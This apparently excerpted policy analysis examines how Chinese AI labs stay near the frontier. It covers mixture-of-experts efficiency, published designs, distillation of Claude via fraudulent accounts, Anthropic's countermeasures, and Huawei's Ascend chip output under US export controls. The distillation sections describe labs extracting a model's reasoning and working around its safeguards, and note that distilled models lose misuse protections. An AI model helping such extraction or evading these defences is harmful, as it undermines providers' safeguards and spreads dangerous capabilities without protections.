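| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
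| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

### Cheaper methods

Meta needed 30.8 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek needed to train V3 on about the same amount of text. Most of the difference comes from V3's design, which is called mixture of experts. Most of V3's parameters are in separate groups, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. V3 therefore uses only 5.5 per cent of its parameters for each token, while Llama uses all of them. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 still did better than Llama on most benchmarks.

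The mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic but not memory, because every expert has to be kept in memory in case the router picks it. It also needs fast links between chips, since a token's experts may be on different ones.

V4-Flash shows how far the compute needed to train a capable model had fallen by 2026. Training it took about a quarter fewer operations than training V3, but its base model outperforms the base model of V3.2, an improved V3, on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek ran.

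Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters per token, according to *Kimi K3*, an online guide by Diogenes and Oratis. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as V4-Pro, the run took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the average speed of V3's training run, about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, 20,000 H100s would need five weeks. DeepSeek reportedly has 20,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), so even it could complete a run of that size, though it also needs chips for experiments and customers.

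Compressed attention saves memory. Attention is the step in which a model looks back at earlier text, using numbers it has stored for every earlier token in every layer. A common design stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. With 60 layers and two bytes per number, a model would need about 246 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens, more than three H100s can hold. DeepSeek says V4 needs about 2 per cent of the memory this design uses, which would be about 5 gigabytes. V4 merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens into one, and in some layers it looks up only the most relevant entries.

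After a million tokens of text, V4-Pro also needs only 27 per cent as much arithmetic as V3.2 to produce the next token. This reduces the compute needed to run the model but has little effect on pre-training. Labs also run models during later training, when a model writes thousands of long attempts at a problem, so the saving helps there too. Any chips no longer needed to serve customers can also be used for research.

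The third method is to train with shorter numbers. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 multiplies twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The export rules treat the two speeds as equal, so a lab that trains with 8-bit numbers gets up to twice as much work from a chip with the same total processing performance (TPP).

V4 stores most of its experts at 4 bits per parameter. Storing 1.6 trillion parameters takes 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each but 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits, so the model would fit on 10 H100s instead of 40. DeepSeek notes that current chips don't compute any faster in this format, though future ones could be a third more efficient.

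Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, measured by how much the model improved for a given amount of compute. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* attributes the gain to two architectural changes, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training recipes. K2 came out a year before K3, so this is roughly one year's progress at one lab.

Labs that become more efficient at the same rate don't gain on each other, but a lab that is a year behind can use this year's methods to reach last year's level. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about a quarter of the compute it had at the end of 2025. If methods became 2.5 times as efficient over that year, a lab a year behind would need only a tenth of OpenAI's end-of-2025 compute, or about 174,000 H100e. If half of China's compute went to frontier labs, nine Chinese labs would have had slightly less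 than that each, on average. The lag and ordinary technical progress could therefore explain most of how so many labs stay within twelve months of the frontier, although this treats Moonshot's own efficiency figure as typical of the industry.

### Copying a design that works

A lab that develops a new architecture spends compute on the designs that fail as well as the one that works. If it tries ten designs and publishes the best, a second lab can start with that one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all publish their models' weights and describe their methods in technical reports, so they save each other a good deal of compute.

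DeepSeek, for example, introduced multi-head latent attention in V2 in 2024, according to *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026). The model stores a short summary of each earlier token instead of a full entry. In V3 that summary has 576 numbers per layer, compared with 2,048 in the common arrangement.

Moonshot used DeepSeek's latent attention in Kimi K2 a year later but cut the number of attention heads, the units that process earlier text in parallel, from V3's 128 to 64. Using 128 heads would have added 83 per cent to the arithmetic for a text of 128,000 tokens and reduced the model's error by only about 1 per cent, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025). In K3, Moonshot replaced most of DeepSeek's design with its own Kimi Delta Attention. But every fourth attention layer still uses a version of latent attention, according to hfviewer (2026), a website that maps model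 architectures.

Z.ai had more trouble with latent attention. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the company's report on its model, latent attention at first did worse than the common arrangement when combined with Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Z.ai closed the gap by letting Muon treat each attention head separately. It also changed the number of heads, because DeepSeek had chosen the number in V3 to suit the H800. Copying the design saved Z.ai from having to search for one, but it still had to pay for experiments to make the design work in its own model.

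DeepSeek also borrows from other labs. The American researcher Keller Jordan and his colleagues developed the Muon optimizer in 2024, and Moonshot adapted it for large models. DeepSeek used it for V4 with some of Moonshot's settings. V4 also contains an improved version of a ByteDance idea that DeepSeek had found unstable in large models, and a small trick that DeepSeek credits partly to OpenAI.

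Labs can copy software too. DeepSeek wrote a program that lets chips exchange data while they calculate, and reports that it makes ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. DeepSeek published the version for Nvidia chips, so a competitor can use it without repeating months of engineering.

### Did the chip shortage cause the savings?

Many people argue that the controls made Chinese labs more efficient by depriving them of chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that technical commentators attributed R1's low cost partly to engineering ingenuity under the controls. If they are right, the controls reduced both China's supply of compute and the compute each lab needed, so their net effect on the number of labs could be small.

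Some of DeepSeek's engineering looks like a response to the rules, because the lab worked hard to make up for the H800's slower links. In V3, it limited each token to experts on a few servers, which reduced traffic between servers. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second. At that ratio, the 200 gigabytes per second that an H800 can send in each direction are enough for about 1,200 trillion operations per second, more than three times the speed that V3's training run achieved. This holds only inside a server, since links between servers are slower, but the link-speed limit the US set in 2022 evidently did little to hold back a skilled lab.

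The larger savings are harder to attribute to the controls. Google researchers showed in 2017 that mixture of experts works in large language models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, and most of that period came before the controls.

American labs with plenty of chips use the same methods. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token and stores most of them in about 4 bits. OpenAI said training it took 2.1 million H100-hours, fewer than DeepSeek's V3 took. Any company that pays for chips benefits from efficiency. DeepSeek would have had reason to economise even without export controls, because its money came from a hedge fund.

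Moonshot's behaviour doesn't fit the argument well either. When it could rent Nvidia chips abroad, it used its more efficient methods to build a bigger model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents the model as the first open one with 2.8 trillion parameters. Unlike DeepSeek with R1, Moonshot did not sell K3 as a cheap substitute. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

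Finding cheaper training methods also takes compute. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work, not to the final training runs of released models. A lab with few chips has a strong motive to look for better methods but can test fewer of them, a problem Alibaba's Lin Junyang also complained about in January 2026.

The controls probably sped up work on coping with slow links between chips and on getting more out of each chip, but most of the fall in T would likely have happened without them. American labs can also read DeepSeek's reports and apply the same methods to far more chips, so even the savings the controls caused don't give Chinese labs a lasting advantage.

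### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a lab sends a strong "teacher" model a large number of tasks, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains a "student" model on the rest. Labs routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained specialist V4 models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into a single model. The dispute is about labs distilling other companies' models without permission.

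Distillation mainly saves compute after pre-training. Suppose a student model can solve a hard coding task once in 100 attempts. The lab would have to generate about 100 attempts to get one good solution to train on, but only about two if it used a teacher model that succeeds half the time. The lab still needs a capable base model to train, so distillation doesn't replace pre-training.

OpenAI has complained of Chinese distillation since early 2025. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"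 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The largest accusations came in September. Three US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory on 8 September. Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
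| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Together they come to about 190 million. The other two labs are MiniMax and SenseTime, an older AI company best known for image recognition.

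China's Commerce Ministry rejected the US government's accusations as baseless in fact and in law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Anthropic is the only source for its figures, and it competes with these labs and supports the chip controls. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented millions of exchanges, but it could have attributed some to the wrong company, since several labs used the same resellers.

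The totals also include uses other than distillation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models', and that Alibaba used Claude to help write its research software. An exchange can be a one-line answer or part of a long coding session, so the totals don't show how much useful training data each lab got.

If the claim about passing on requests is true, testers who benchmarked the model through Moonshot's own service could have been measuring Claude without knowing it. With open weights, testers can avoid this by running the model themselves.

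### How much distillation helps

According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the US advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop their models. That is hard to reconcile with the work the labs describe in their technical reports. None of them could have distilled a 2.8-trillion-parameter base model or a new attention design from Claude's answers.

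*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the benefits of distillation are very uneven. A lab with no training pipeline for a particular skill can improve quickly by distilling the model that is best at it, but most distillation is fairly harmless work such as cleaning up existing data. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution considers distillation a partial explanation for how Chinese labs get close to the frontier with so much less compute.

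Anthropic has measured part of the benefit of distillation. It trained one model on the full reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 writes before it answers and another on summaries of that reasoning. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the first scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the second scored 71.8 per cent. The comparison did not include a model trained without Claude's help, so the total benefit could be much larger than this 8.6-point difference.

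*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, acknowledges that benchmarks can't separate the contribution of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. SCSP reads Epoch AI's chart as showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 that November. US agencies date the distillation campaigns from late 2024, so the gap grew while they were under way. Distillation was clearly not enough to keep Chinese labs level, though the gap might have grown more without it.

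Distillation can't bring a lab level with the leaders. A lab can distil only the models it can access, and American companies keep some of their strongest models back. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the public. But labs move quickly once a model is out. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. Distillation is therefore better suited to keeping a lab within twelve months of the frontier than to getting it within two or three.

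### Blocking distillation

Anthropic has made distillation much harder since the summer. It now hides or summarises Claude's reasoning, blocks attempts to extract it, and closes some accounts less than two hours after an attack begins. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence suggesting that these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The company has an interest in reporting success, and its figures would not include a lab that distils Claude undetected.

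The case of Z.ai is the most specific evidence that blocking distillation hinders a lab. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which its staff thought had weaker protection. One company's defences may therefore only redirect the copying. Blocked distillation may also be one reason for the expected delay of GLM-5.5, though the November rule on foreign data centres is another.

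Blocking distillation could affect many labs at once. Seven Chinese developers are clearly within twelve months of the frontier, and Anthropic accuses all of them except Meituan of distillation. If blocking added three months to each accused lab's lag, only MiniMax would fall more than twelve months behind. If it added six, DeepSeek and Z.ai would too, while Moonshot and Alibaba would only just stay within twelve months and Xiaomi would be borderline.

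### How independent the labs are

All this borrowing suggests that nine Chinese labs may amount to fewer than nine independent efforts. How far that is true depends on what they borrow:

| What a lab borrows | Does it still count? | Effect on the number of labs |
|---|---|---|
| Published designs and software | Yes | Raises it by making pre-training cheaper |
| A model's answers | Yes, if it pre-trains its own base model | Raises it while the lab has access to the teacher |
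| A model's weights, as its own base model | No | Lowers it if the lab gives up pre-training |

Open weights can help a lab keep developing its own base models or give it a reason to stop. Moonshot and Z.ai used what DeepSeek published to improve their own base models, while Baichuan stopped pre-training and built on Alibaba's Qwen. Free weights are probably most tempting to a lab that is already struggling, because it can keep selling a decent product without paying for pre-training.

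Shared designs are weak evidence that these labs aren't independent. American labs also copy one another, and Moonshot and Z.ai changed the designs they took from DeepSeek. Moonshot has since replaced most of what it took. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, both labs could keep working from their current designs, though they would have to pay for more failed experiments.

Distilling from the same American model is a more serious dependence, because one company can cut off several labs in the same month. The labs' models may also pick up the same faults. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards against misuse don't carry over to models distilled from it, so several labs could end up with models that have similar dangerous capabilities and similarly weak safeguards.

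This changes the accident risk that a forecaster should infer from the count. Suppose each of nine labs has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 37 per cent. If half of each lab's risk comes from a single flaw that they all share, the chance of at least one accident falls to about 23 per cent, but there is a 2.5 per cent chance that all nine labs have one. Nobody has measured how much of the risk Chinese labs share. The full count is a better guide to racing, because competitors that copied their methods put as much pressure on a lab to release its model as competitors that invented their own.

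## Whether the controls sped up China's own AI chips

Better methods reduce the number of chips a lab needs, but every lab still needs some. The substitution hypothesis predicts that a growing share of these chips will be Chinese. The controls both help and hinder Chinese chipmakers.

A chipmaker's output is the smallest of the amounts that its orders, logic dies, memory and packaging lines would each allow:

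output = min(orders, logic dies, memory, packaging)

The chip controls increase orders for Chinese AI chips, while the controls on chipmaking machines and memory reduce the supply of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needed to make them. If memory is the scarcest input, extra orders will lengthen the waiting list and raise prices, but they won't increase chip output until memory makers expand production. Higher profits can pay for that expansion only if the memory makers can get the machines.

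### How Huawei makes an Ascend

Huawei designs the Ascend itself, and the design has to suit the factories it can use. A factory prints circuits on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and cuts the wafer into dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those dies work, the same defect rate would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working.

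Huawei seems to have used smaller dies in its latest chip to reduce this problem. The Ascend 910C, its best chip in 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950, from 2026, has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, the yield would be about 18 per cent for the larger die and 35 per cent for the smaller one. A wafer would provide about 14 good dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller.

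Huawei got many of the 910C's dies from TSMC through front companies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei got 2.9 million dies this way, enough for 800,000 of the older Ascend 910B, which has one die, and 1.05 million of the 910C, which has two. A disassembled 910C also contained HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. So Huawei's growth up to 2025 is poor evidence that China had learned to make these chips on its own.

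The other dies come from the Chinese contract chipmaker SMIC. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and SMIC can't buy them. It uses older machines instead and prints each fine layer in several passes, which is slower and causes more errors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that yields were below 50 per cent at SMIC, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC for the same generation of chips.

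Memory is an even harder problem. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight stacks. The new 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory, can't use them because it has only four slots and needs a larger, faster stack in each. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to put the last of the stockpile into 910Cs in 2026.

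CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping it under its own name without naming the manufacturer. Huawei avoided the HBM shortage in its most common new chip, the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory similar to that in phones. It sells the 950PR for prefill, the step in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than generating the answer.

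Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei's production in 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, but not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 per cent of these chips have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, but leaving it out would hardly change the total.

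Packaging, the last step, is probably the one that the controls affect least. A plant mounts the logic dies and memory on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with thousands of wires that connect them. One bad joint can ruin the whole package, including the expensive memory, and Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of 910C packages fail. But Chinese firms have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import many of the machines.

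### What limits production now

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on China's AI chip production, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis reached the same view in 2025. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis no longer considered SMIC the chief bottleneck and expected Huawei's own new factories to rival SMIC's capacity within about a year.

A rough calculation supports them. At the yields worked out above, the logic dies for all 1.5 million Ascends would take about 100,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, so about two months of production would be enough. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips, and its true defect rate could be much higher than in Epoch's example. But yields would have to be several times lower before Huawei needed all of SMIC's advanced capacity.

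The Maybank strategist who said SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity seems to disagree, but his figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the calculation. SMIC makes many products besides Ascends, so it could be full even if logic dies aren't Huawei's tightest limit. A shortage of either dies or memory would also explain the year-long wait for the latest chips.

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend, so most of the 2026 expansion won't reach finished chips until 2027. Huawei will also have to share the memory with Cambricon, Biren, Alibaba and Baidu, which are expanding production of their own chips.

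The memory controls look more effective than the machine controls, at least for now. SMIC's factories are full of foreign equipment, much of it bought since 2022. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, a chip analyst argued in 2025 that SMIC could make millions of Ascend chips even with a 20 per cent yield, because American companies were still selling it advanced machines through loopholes in the rules.

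### How many chips China makes

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by up to a factor of four. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cite a report of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, when about one million Nvidia chips legally reached China. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends of all models that year. For 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both estimate about 800,000.

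The higher figures are more convincing. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910Bs and 910Cs by the end of March 2026. If Huawei sold 800,000 chips in 2025 and just under 300,000 in early 2026, that leaves around 400,000 for 2024 and earlier. Epoch may have relied on some of the same industry sources as SemiAnalysis, so this isn't an independent check. But Lutnick's figure is very hard to reconcile with later sales, and as the commerce secretary enforcing the controls, he has a reason to prefer a low number. He may also have meant only chips made without TSMC's dies.

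Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues put its share at 55 per cent in 2025, leaving 45 per cent for Chinese suppliers and AMD. Nvidia's share fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the market research firm IDC. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) gives IDC's shares and the unit sales of the two leaders. The other unit figures in the table are calculated from suppliers' shares of a market of about two million chips.

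| Supplier | Share, first half of 2026 | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei (Ascend) | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba's Zhenwu) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu's Kunlun) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |
| Others | 19% | about 380,000 |

Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks sold more than they had a year earlier. By July, Chinese chips made up more than half of the market, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

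To reach 1.5 million Ascends for the full year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 60 per cent more than in the first. That is possible, since it planned to add the 950DT late in the year. Cambricon's full-year plan for 500,000 accelerators looks much less likely after a first half of about 100,000.

Shares of units are also a poor measure of shares of compute. IDC didn't specify which chips Nvidia had sold, or whether its count includes the banned B200 and B300. Very few can have been licensed H200s, because hardly any had reached China by July. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they would be equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, and Huawei's 572,000 chips would have at least twice their combined peak speed. If they were all B200s, Nvidia would have sold several times as much compute as Huawei.

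Epoch AI converts Huawei's expected 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), less than 4 per cent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia worldwide. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites a lower estimate for Huawei from the Institute for Progress of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100e.

Even 880,000 H100e is tiny compared with Nvidia's output, but it is nearly twice the total compute that ChinaTalk estimates China had legally bought from Nvidia and AMD by early 2026. Together with Cambricon's chips and the licensed H200s, it would increase the compute inside China by up to two thirds in a year. Counting only Huawei's 950PRs, as Chan did in his testimony to Congress, gives an increase of about 40 per cent.

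### How good the chips are

Huawei's newest chip is less powerful than its predecessor by the performance measure in the US rules. The table uses published specifications collected by Epoch AI and by Blablová and Rahman.

| Chip | Released | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | 0.38 | 64 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.76 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 0.51 | 128 | 1,600 |
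| Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 0.51 | 96 or 144 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 288 | 8,000 |

The table slightly understates the 950's capabilities. The 910C has no special circuits for 8-bit numbers, so it processes them no faster than 16-bit ones, and the 950 is about a third faster than the 910C at 8-bit work. The 950 can also perform 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but the B300 can perform 13,500 trillion, nearly seven times as many.

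In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese chips were catching up. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but Nvidia's B200 was only three times as fast as Huawei's 910C. Measured in H100 equivalents, Nvidia's B300 is now about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. The gap began to widen again as Huawei moved from TSMC's dies to SMIC's, as one would expect if the controls on chipmaking machines and contract manufacturing were working. Nvidia's progress would have widened it somewhat anyway.

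For some buyers, the Ascend 950DT's lower price partly makes up for this. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A company that mostly runs trained models might find the 950DT decent value, if its engineers can get the software to work.

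Huawei also connects more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend chips with a fast optical network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. A new Huawei system will link up to 8,192, but data travelling between distant chips will have to pass through several shared connections. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows the system down.

Cottier and Bye studied satellite images of one of Huawei's largest data centres, a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, because more cooling means more electricity and so more chips. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, with an estimated total of 286 megawatts, and three of them were already running. From Huawei's chip sales in the months before each building opened, they estimate that the campus is using about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

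These chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger has plenty of land and power, so the comparison suggests that a shortage of chips keeps China's data centres small. It doesn't measure China's total compute, because Horinger had received about 11 per cent of the 910Cs sold by then, and most of the rest are at smaller or less visible sites.

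### Would China have built them anyway?

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the US controls of October 2022. The government set up a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and another of 204 billion in 2019, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that criticises the chip controls. China's 2017 national AI plan listed hardware as one of its weaknesses. Huawei launched its Ascend line of AI chips in 2018, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips.

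Companies outside AI were making the same effort. By May 2021 the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working full time on removing American suppliers from its production, and they had been doing so for two years, according to CSIS.

American pressure on Chinese technology companies also began before 2022. In 2018 Washington started urging the Dutch government to block a sale of EUV machines to SMIC, and in 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence to sell to the company. YMTC's campaign began at about the same time. Of these examples, only the 2014 fund and the 2017 plan clearly came before this pressure. The rest show that China wanted self-reliance before the AI chip controls, but not that it would have wanted self-reliance as much without pressure from Washington.

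State funding grew after the controls. The third national chip fund, set up in 2024, had 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), 69 per cent more than the second, which was 47 per cent larger than the first. The larger increase could be a response to the controls, but three funds are too few to establish a trend, and advanced chip factories have also become more expensive.

Spending patterns are better evidence. According to The Cipher Brief, total chip investment in China dipped slightly in early 2025, while spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 per cent. The US doesn't restrict the machines that the Dutch company Besi sells for joining dies together, and China's share of Besi's sales rose from 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Chinese companies seem to be investing in the steps that the controls made scarce and the few advanced techniques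 still open to them.

Buyers have also reacted to the controls. Nvidia's deliveries to China fell by about 530,000 chips between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, after the US began to require licences for the H20, while Huawei's rose by up to 270,000. The platform companies also moved towards Chinese suppliers after the November 2026 rule. Some of Huawei's growth would have come from the AI boom anyway, but buyers would probably not have turned away from Nvidia during a boom unless one of the two governments was restricting its sales.

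Some of this buying may not reflect real demand for compute. The historian Chris Miller suggests in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that the controls may have led state-owned firms to think they ought to own AI chips, whether or not they could use them. He admits that the evidence is weak. If he is right, some of the money still reached Chinese chipmakers, but the chips did little for AI labs.

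The controls have also discouraged some purchases of Huawei's Ascend chips. Blablová and Rahman note that companies could face American sanctions for using Huawei's chips anywhere in the world. This risk gives platform companies with business abroad a reason to buy from other suppliers, such as their own chip subsidiaries.

### Beijing's own import limits

The Chinese government has been restricting Nvidia's sales too. It has urged companies to buy Chinese chips, and they need its approval to import even the Nvidia chips that comply with American rules, according to *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026). Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report from early November that Beijing had withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong.

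A shipment of that size would be equivalent to about two thirds of Huawei's expected output in 2026. The number is a little puzzling, because Nvidia's one large quarter of licensed sales would correspond to fewer than 200,000 H200s. It may include chips that customers had ordered but Nvidia hadn't yet delivered. Even a third as many chips would have been an important addition to China's supply.

Feith suggests that some Chinese officials may want to force labs to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips or may think that companies can get better chips by smuggling and renting. Whatever the motive, Beijing now provides part of Huawei's protection from Nvidia.

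This weakens the claim that Washington gave Huawei its market. If the US had allowed unlimited sales, Beijing could still have limited them to protect its own industry, as it did with the H200. But Beijing might have been less willing to do so if it had trusted the US supply. In *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026), Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese government trade institute, says that Washington eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences. From Beijing's point of view, a lab that depends on H200s could lose its supply at any time, as happened two weeks after the report about the shipment.

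### Did the controls build a competitor?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has often said that the controls forced American companies to give up China's $50 billion AI chip market to Huawei. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument in 2026. Protected from foreign competition and with more Chinese customers, Huawei expanded its research and production and improved its chips. Its executives have acknowledged that American policy contributed to this.

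This argument is right only if Chinese companies bought Chinese chips in place of Nvidia chips they would otherwise have bought, and if that money led to more or better Chinese chips. The change in market shares is good evidence that Nvidia lost sales, although Beijing caused some of those losses. The evidence for the second condition is much weaker, because Huawei's output grew largely on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, and its first flagship chip to rely mainly on SMIC has less computing power, measured in H100 equivalents, than its predecessor.

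The argument is strongest for software. Nvidia's customers stay with it partly because their programs use CUDA, the company's software platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer and has a reputation for bugs. Improving it takes many demanding users who report problems, and the controls gave Huawei such users without it having to win them from Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this kind of cycle could improve Huawei's Ascend chips faster than their specifications suggest, but that it is still at an early stage. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, makes the same point about CUDA in Global Times, a state-run newspaper. He also says that Chinese chips can already replace Nvidia's for many tasks in running models, but that training the next generation is harder.

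Huang and Global Times both have an interest in looser controls, but they could still be right about software, which the controls on chipmaking machines and memory don't directly restrict.

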